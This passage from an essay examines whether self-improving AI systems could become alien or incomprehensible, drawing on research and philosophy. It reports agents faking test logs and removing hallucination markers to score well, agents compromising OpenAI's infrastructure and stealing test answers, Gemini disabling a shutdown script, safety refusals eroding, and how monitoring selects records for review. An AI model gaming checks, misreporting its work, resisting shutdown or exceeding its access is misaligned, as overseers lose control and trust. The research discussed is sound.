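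The problem persisted in many later models, but not all. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, except Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes reasoned illegibly before giving a readable answer. Their reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models rely on only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so some of the illegible text was helping them answer correctly. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, less legible reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer. Developers may therefore be able to remove a good deal of the illegible text without losing much accuracy.

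### Setting its own practice tasks

R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems. Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has one model both write the exercises and solve them. In each exercise, the model has to predict the output of a short Python program, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer.

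The reward for writing an exercise depends on how hard the model then finds it:

reward = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if every attempt fails.

If the model attempts an exercise eight times, the exercise scores 0.75 when the model solves it twice and 0.25 when the model solves it six times. An exercise the model always or never solves scores zero. Training therefore favours exercises near the limit of what the model can do, and these get harder as the model improves.

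Starting from one trivial program that returned its own input, the method raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 percentage points. The trained model outperformed comparable models whose developers had used tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. People also chose the three kinds of exercise, the interpreter and the formula for difficulty, but the model wrote the exercises themselves, and people could read them only afterwards.

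In a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found a chain of thought about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they called an "uh-oh moment". A small model trained on a lot of science fiction can produce such a sentence without having that aim. The example still shows that rewarding correct code does little to constrain what else the model writes.

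### Rewriting the code around the weights

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model with frozen weights and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats a loop:

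1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have better odds and agents with many offspring have worse ones, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. On one of the two tests, the best candidates go on to a total of 200.
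5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues held fixed the agent that made the changes, progress soon tapered off. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the latest improvement could have missed that agent.

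The gains carried over to a model that had played no part in the search. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The improvements were ordinary engineering: viewing a file by line, replacing an exact piece of text, making several attempts and choosing the best. All the changes were in Python rather than in the weights, so a programmer can read each one and see why it might help. In that respect this system is easier to follow than R1-Zero, though it rewrote far more of itself.

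Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in the coding runs, but they also ran an experiment on hallucination, a model's habit of making things up. Some agents had claimed to run tests that they never ran, and had written fake logs of the results. The researchers added markers that would expose fake tool use, and scored agents on avoiding it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The researchers could also detect this misbehaviour by reading the agent's changes.

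People chose the coding tests, the frozen model and the rules for running the archive, and the agents could not edit those rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, loosen that restriction by making the procedure for self-modification editable too. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, that procedure, *f*, becomes part of Π.

### AI agents in the laboratories' own research

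None of these experiments produced a leading commercial model. The companies that build such models now use AI agents throughout the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total.

The figure measures how long agents run. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who keeps six agents busy for four hours adds three agent-workdays, whether the agents find something important or spend the time fixing a bug they introduced. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI does three quarters of OpenAI's research.

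OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, which is a better guide to who shapes the next model. Research code was the largest category in January and had grown further by August, as had technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small share. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because so few came. Some of what engineers once learned from each other's failures presumably now stays in a session between one researcher and an agent.

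The division of labour between people and agents shifted even during the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. Some of that increase may have come from OpenAI's researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. In interviews, the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's contribution to pretraining matters more for premise 2 than how long agents can run, because a decision about pretraining affects every weight in the model.

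Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic drew up a list of task types from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades, so the estimate of how much people still contribute came partly from the AI.

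The outside evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the basis for that conclusion on trust.

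### When safety drifts

A smaller human share would matter less if what people put in at the start survived later changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested whether it does in agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows. They looked for *misevolution*, meaning self-evolution that takes an agent in a harmful direction.

One coding agent kept a memory of its earlier work and used it for new tasks, while its weights stayed the same. After it built up this memory, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another experiment, an automatic search rearranged the steps of an agent's workflow to improve its ordinary programming, and the agent's refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 46.3 to 6.3 per cent.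 Shao and colleagues also found that models trained with Absolute Zero were less safe than the models they started from.

This can happen without any bad intention. Suppose a customer-service agent remembers that customers who received refunds left high ratings, so it starts offering refunds to people who only asked a question. It has drawn the wrong lesson from accurate memories. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material rather than rules restored some of its refusals, but not all.

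*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han et al., 2025) reports a related effect, in which models that began by following their rules abandoned them after repeatedly being rewarded for breaking them. These experiments mostly use small models or test refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken. They show that safety training can wear away, but not that agents develop new aims of their own. Anthropic still warns, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that rare misalignment in fully self-improving systems might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

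### What people can keep hold of

The obvious reply to premise 2 is that people still set the goal, the tests and the stopping rule. This is almost completely right for AlphaZero, because its goal was exactly what people wanted. The reply is weaker when a test is only a proxy for the goal. The agent that removed the hallucination markers passed the test its makers had written, and the coding agents that lost their refusals were improving on tests that did not measure refusal.

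The stopping rule has had some use. It let people stop a particular line of development, though the research as a whole carried on. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on Astra further, and in the following week the computing power for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

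A rule for stopping also needs agreement on when its conditions are met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Commercial pressure may make such judgements harder. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove it. The study invited 182 people to get these 25 interviews, and the sample leans towards people who already study the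 subject. The academics who took part were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

Logging every change helps auditors more with code than with weights. A person can read the whole history of 80 rounds of Python edits. A log of weight updates would be just as complete, but each step would contain billions of small numerical changes. There can also be too many records for people to review. In August, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. A second system, which examines finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. People can open any record, but in practice AI selects the ones they read.

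Developers could also tell an AI to prefer designs that people can follow. DeepSeek's language reward is a small working example, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding transparency to the criteria by which a self-improving system selects its successors. This should work best where legibility is easy to measure, as it is for the language of a text or the length of a program. Scoring whether an explanation is true is much harder, and a system under pressure to score well may learn to produce explanations that merely look clear. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping one part of the system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it. In their own experiment, the agent beat a hallucination detector by editing the log it relied on, which suggests that the unmodifiable part would have to include the evidence as well as the evaluator.

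## What "alien" means and whether training leads there

According to premise 3, a self-evolving system may be alien, which can mean at least four things. A mind is alien in *origin* if a process unlike human birth and upbringing produced it. It is alien in *concepts* if it sorts the world into categories that people do not recognise, and alien in *aims* if it pursues outcomes that no person would care about. It can also be alien in its *form of life*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared needs, habits and activities that give a creature's words and reasoning their point.

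A mind can be alien in one sense and familiar in another. AlphaZero's origin is about as alien as a chess player's can be, because it learned chess only from games against itself. Yet McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could read many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. It also has the same aim as any other player, which is to win. The machine in a well-known thought experiment has an alien aim, since it cares only about how many paperclips exist, but it would need a fairly ordinary concept of a paperclip. A chat assistant can discuss grief in terms anyone would follow while running as many copies at once, with no lasting memory of what it said.

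A system with alien concepts would be harder to understand, and one with alien aims would be harder to trust. An alien origin is harmless in itself and matters mainly because it gives us reason to expect alien concepts and aims.

### The bat, the lion and the interpreter

Some philosophers have thought that people can never understand certain minds. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel used the example of bats, which navigate by echolocation. A person can imagine having webbed arms, seeing badly and spending the day upside down in an attic, but Nagel argued that this only gives an idea of what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He thought there might be facts about experience that humans could never have the concepts to express.

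Nagel's argument concerns experience, though. Zoologists know a good deal about how bat sonar works and can often predict how a bat will use it, which Nagel did not dispute. An engineer might likewise have a usable account of how an AI works, whether the AI has an inner life that no person could imagine or none at all.

Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, take him to mean that a lion's goals, instincts and perceived world are so unlike a person's that people would not understand it even if it spoke fluent English. Shortly before this remark, Wittgenstein describes people who have mastered the language of a country whose way of life is strange to them, yet still do not understand its inhabitants.

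A language model differs from Wittgenstein's talking lion because it learned English from a vast record of human lives, whereas the lion would bring a lion's life to the language. The model has never been hungry, but it uses the word "hungry" much as people do. A strict follower of Wittgenstein might deny that it understands the word, since it takes no part in human activities such as eating. That is a serious doubt about the model's grasp of human language, but a weaker reason to expect that people won't understand what it says.

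Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, attacked the idea of a mind beyond interpretation in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, also from 1974. He disputed the claim that two groups might divide up the world so differently that neither could state the other's truths. If they did, he reasoned, one group's language should resist translation into the other's.

Davidson argued that nobody could have grounds for calling a creature's noises a language if they were completely untranslatable. One possible ground is that the creature's sentences fit the facts, which just means that they are true. The sentences would then have to be largely true and also impossible to translate. But the best account of truth that Davidson knew, from the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. For example, "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Without the English half, the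 account doesn't explain what makes the French sentence true. Davidson also held that people work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, so they would have no grounds for crediting the creature with beliefs either.

Davidson then considered languages that people can translate only in part. His example was a man who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat whose smaller mast stands in a different place. The man may have misjudged the mast, or he may use "yawl" differently. A listener can weigh these explanations only by assuming that the man is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it is on the water. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought that no interpreter could do without it. People can therefore recognize a difference in concepts only when they agree about much else, and no exact line separates differences in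 concepts from differences in opinion.

Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so can never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. One of them could use Davidson's reasoning to wrongly conclude that there is nothing to understand. Davidson's defenders can answer that these people still share most of their everyday beliefs with physicists. That seems right, but they still couldn't follow the physics, which is close to the situation people fear with AI.

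If Davidson is right, a machine that talks sensibly in English about trains, tax returns and the weather must have some concepts that people can translate. People can treat its output as language only if they have already found it mostly right about ordinary things. His argument does not exclude a machine that has all the ordinary concepts and some others that people would struggle to learn, or one that is insincere in language people can easily interpret.

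A network's English may come from only part of what the network does, and Davidson's argument gives no reason to think the rest involves beliefs. But a process can be dangerous without involving beliefs. Nobody would call Thompson's tone-detecting circuit a mind, yet its maker could not fully explain how it worked.

### Predicting people and being one

The best-known argument that today's training produces something alien comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they argue that a system can learn to predict many people without becoming like any of them. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she would confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and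 her predictions would get worse. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore move it away from drunkenness.

One objection is that people often predict others by putting themselves in their place. To guess what Alice will do when angry, a person may let some part of themselves get angry and see what follows. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works because human brains share a basic design, so each can serve as a model for another. A language model starts from random weights and has no such template. They don't rule out a machine having something like a human mental state, but they think nobody should expect training on prediction to produce one by default. In their view, a model trained only on humanity's kindest sentences would imitate kindness movingly but would not be kind.

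The argument works well against the idea that training on human text must produce human feelings or aims. It is much weaker support for the claim that the model's concepts would be alien, and may even count against it, since an actress who can predict every drunk in the bar must know a great deal about drunkenness. The analogy is also circular about aims, because the actress has a life of her own to return to after the performance, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable.

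*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, suggests that training may not produce an alien intelligence. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this view, it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and preferences in human terms, as one would those of a character in a novel, even if it makes little sense to discuss the network's.

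The model explains several odd results, including the emergent misalignment that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. If training moves a language model toward the sort of character who would write such code, then examples of adding security holes unasked would move it toward a malicious character, while examples of writing them for a lesson would move it toward a helpful one. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a language model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

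They are less sure whether the character is all there is. One extreme view pictures the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable aims of its own. At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, much as a model with only pretraining would, rather than pursuing any aim of its own.

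Another of their tests is harder to fit to the operating-system picture. In the prompt, a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability exercise (heads) and working out how to poison a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message and say how the coin landed. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the model from which Anthropic had trained it typically put the chance near even. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The effect was benign here, but it suggests that later training can change more than the Assistant character.

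Marks and colleagues think training usually settles on a character because reusing one is easier than building a new source of goals. That reason weakens as the later stages of training grow. AlphaZero had no characters to reuse, so any goal-directed behaviour it learned had to come from another source. Marks and colleagues also expect their account to become less useful if developers train systems on material with no human counterpart, such as genomic data or readings from industrial sensors. They had not noticed it becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when later training grew substantially. However, this was an impression from experience, and Anthropic has an interest in its assistant being a well-behaved character.

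This matters for self-evolution because a system that learns more from its own trials learns proportionally less from human writing. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers fit either account. Cheating in an exam is very human, but reinforcement learning can also teach a system with no human character to pursue a score by any available means.

Even a successful Assistant would exist in an unusual way. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like it to have that fiction rarely describes, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. They want developers to add characters with such traits to the training data. That data already includes text about earlier assistants, so later models may come to imitate a nonhuman but increasingly familiar kind of character.

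### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

Whatever a system's aims, its concepts might be familiar if the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. This idea is called the *natural abstractions hypothesis* and is associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. For example, nobody can track the position of every molecule of gas in a sealed box, and small errors soon grow until the details are useless for prediction. But a few summary quantities, such as energy and volume, are enough to predict nearly everything about how the gas will behave later. Any system that has to predict the gas, such as a human physicist or a neural network, therefore has good reason to find those quantities. According to the hypothesis, much of the world is like this, and many human concepts are summaries of this kind.

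*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, gives two reasons an AI might not share human concepts. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people may have settled on one because it suited their needs. There may also be more useful concepts that nobody has found. The essay argues that the likelihood of alien concepts depends on the type of concept. For dogs and tables, there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people already use. In theoretical physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones, so a more capable system would probably go further. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised domains, just as the concept of a pawn became useful only after people invented chess.

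Most of the experimental evidence concerns everyday concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A *representation* here is the list of numbers into which a network turns a picture or a sentence. The lists in two networks may have different lengths and no entries in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together:

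score = (nearest neighbours that both networks pick) ÷ *k*, averaged over all items,

where *k* is the number of neighbours each network may pick. Suppose *k* is 3 and one item is a photograph of a beagle with its caption. The image network places it nearest to another beagle, a fox and a sofa. The language network, which sees only captions, places it nearest to the other beagle, the fox and a dog show. They agree on two out of three, so the beagle scores 0.67.

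Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language networks that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of image networks, despite being trained only on text. Huh and colleagues suggest that every extra task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that a capable network could use. They also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so different senses may never lead to identical representations.

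Two measurement problems have since narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look alike by chance. Measures that compare whole representations give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of each representation divided by the number of items compared. Depth also makes chance matches more likely, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

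To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings so that captions no longer matched pictures, then measured the scores again. When they counted only similarity above that baseline, the convergence of whole representations largely disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items didn't match. They called this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

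The surviving agreement may also be coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Koepke and colleagues point out that in such a small collection, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When each network picked ten neighbours, one image network and one language network scored 0.135 on the original collection, against about 0.01 by chance. When Koepke and colleagues had them choose from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. For a photograph of a car and its caption, the image network might now pick a car in the same pose, while the language network might pick a caption about the same model of car.

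Pairs of networks that both worked with images, or both with text, kept their agreement as the collection grew, so a larger collection does not by itself ruin the measure. The score for image networks against text networks also held steady when the number of neighbours was raised in proportion to the collection, to 1 per cent of its size. So the two kinds of network agree on broad categories and differ on the details within them. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

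Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for picking the best layers can remove the signs of global convergence, which leaves the question open. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of one scene, and that such noise weakens measured agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what networks converge to.

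Agreement about inputs may also be weak evidence that models reason alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The models were most alike in how they processed a problem before deciding on an answer, and this similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on a common measure of similarity (0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity seems to come from shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated in large networks, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

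None of this compares networks with people directly. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so networks trained on them could agree because they share human data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and some of the agreement may come from accidental correlations. The results make it unlikely that a network trained on human pictures and text has a wholly foreign idea of a dog, but we can infer little from them about a system that has moved on from human data to data it makes itself.

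### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a better test of specialised concepts, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions.

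Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. From a given position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the selected line a higher weighted total of activity than the rejected ones at every step, with as many weights as possible at zero. Suppose three units have activity 3, 1 and 2 on the selected line and 1, 1 and 4 on a rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give totals of 3 and 1, so they pick out something that the selected line has more of. The layers in the study had up to 16,384 units.

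Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were useless for teaching. Some stood for familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. For each candidate concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions showing that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training led to better test results than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

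The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
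| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain is still more than twice that, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

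One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster.

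The failures also suggest that much of what looks alien in AlphaZero's play may be familiar concepts with unfamiliar priorities. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the concept of giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying, then rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Human players learn early to value material and a safe king, and AlphaZero appears to give these less weight.

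The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although people at this level do that routinely. A more important limitation for premise 3 is that the filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another copy of AlphaZero, so the ideas hardest to pass on may never have reached the grandmasters. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what a self-taught system has discovered, but it doesn't measure how much they would never learn.

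### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

According to the Chicago essay, alien concepts are most likely to appear in theoretical physics. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports on a book excerpt, published on 30 November, in which Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

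Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes an AI model that found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, though nobody yet understands why the design works. Physicists may yet explain it, as they have explained other things that worked before anyone knew why. The case shows that a solution can baffle experts whether or not the system that found it has anything like a mind.

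Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. The chess experiment gives him some support, but Been Kim, one of the researchers behind it, had a ready supply of chess puzzles, and AlphaZero could provide an answer to each. According to Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent. A grandmaster can also use an idea without being able to put it into words, whereas scientists have to explain their methods to one another.

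## What it would take to comprehend such a system

Premise 4 is that people may be unable to comprehend a self-evolving system, meaning that nobody could follow an explanation of how it works and use that explanation to predict new behaviour. People who disagree about whether anyone understands today's models often mean different things by "understand".

Knowing the training recipe is the easiest of these. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Anyone who reads those lines can know exactly how training will adjust the weights, but they will still know very little about the millions of weights that result.

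A researcher may also be able to interpret a single part of the system. This is usually a *neuron*, a small unit that combines some incoming numbers and passes on one number, its *activation*. If a neuron's activation is high on passages about Colorado and low elsewhere, the researcher can label it "Colorado" and move on to the next neuron.

Researchers can sometimes explain a single behaviour without examining a model's neurons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving mathematics problems at a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused because it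 could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Their explanation correctly predicted new behaviour, but it did not show how the weights had produced the confusion.

Surveying the whole system would require an account of everything it does. Researchers have come close with the clock-arithmetic networks, which can only be asked a few thousand questions, but nobody has come close with a large language model. So premise 4 is plainly true of today's models if it demands a survey of the whole, and false if it means that people can't explain anything these models do. It remains uncertain how much of the models' behavior people can explain, and whether anything prevents them from eventually explaining all of it.

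### Not yet followed, or impossible to follow

Premise 4 depends on a distinction that the philosopher Paul Humphreys drew in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check by hand.

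Ordinary opacity can lessen with study. Some of AlphaZero's ideas were apparently less opaque to the grandmasters in the chess experiment after they studied its moves. Essential opacity is a much stronger claim, and a model's size doesn't establish it. Reading Kimi K3's weights would take a person tens of thousands of years, so the model is essentially opaque if every weight counts as a relevant element. But by that standard a box of gas is essentially opaque too, and physicists understand gases well through a few summary quantities. To show that a network will always be opaque, someone would have to show that it has no such summaries, that it has too many for people to use, or that human minds can't grasp them.

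The limits of human understanding also change. Linear algebra would have looked alien to a hunter-gatherer, yet undergraduates learn it in a term. And a team can understand something that no member understands alone. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but each part has an engineer who can explain it to the others.

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers in late summer 2025 which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration. One researcher, who worked at a leading AI company, described a progressive loss of understanding. This researcher thought it would be a major milestone if people could not understand how a model works at all. Another would be a model that no longer wrote out a chain of thought, so that people might know how it worked but could not read its reasoning. The last would be feats that humans could not comprehend even if the model "tried its very best to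 explain" them, just as no one could explain a language model to a 10-year-old.

But ten-year-olds grow up, and some become AI researchers, so the comparison describes temporary opacity. Nagel's imaginary people, who never develop beyond the age of nine, better illustrate essential opacity, but nothing in the interview shows that human adults would be in that position relative to a future AI.

For a self-evolving system, the difference may matter less than it seems. If people need 15 years to absorb an explanation and the system replaces itself every few months, they will always be studying a version that no longer exists. Wiener had the same worry about speed. The researcher who proposed the milestones, however, expected the change to be gradual and thought others were wrong to imagine it as all or nothing.

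People can still learn about the world from a system whose workings they don't understand. Sullivan (2022) argues that what they can learn from a neural network is usually limited less by its complexity than by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. If a network predicts which moles will turn cancerous, doctors learn little from it until separate studies connect its predictions to how the disease develops. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, likewise argue that neuroscientists can use such networks for prediction without giving up understanding. This is some reassurance for physicists like Krenn, who fear solutions they can't follow, but it helps less with premise 4, because a person could learn a good deal of medicine from a system without being able to predict what it will do next.

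### Why the parts looked tangled

Until recently, most researchers thought that people could rarely interpret even single neurons. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to have several unrelated functions.

The leading explanation was *superposition*. According to this idea, a network that has more concepts to keep track of than neurons to hold them will spread each concept over several neurons and let the concepts overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts: cars, cats and grief. It can give each concept a direction, 120° from the others:

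car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), grief = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair lists the activations of the two neurons. To check for cats, a later part of the network multiplies each current activation by the matching number in the cat pair and adds the results. If the text is only about cats, this gives (−0.5)² + 0.87², or about 1. The same check for cars gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If the text is about cars and cats, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both checks give about 0.5, which is weaker but still readable. If all three concepts appear, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing.

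The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely appear together, and with thousands of neurons there is room for many more directions. But a person who watched only the second neuron would see its activity rise for cats and fall for grief without understanding why.

Researchers built *sparse autoencoders* to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which they train on the activations of the original. It has more units than the original has neurons, and it has to rebuild the original activations while using as few of its units as possible. Training minimises

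(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total activation of the units),

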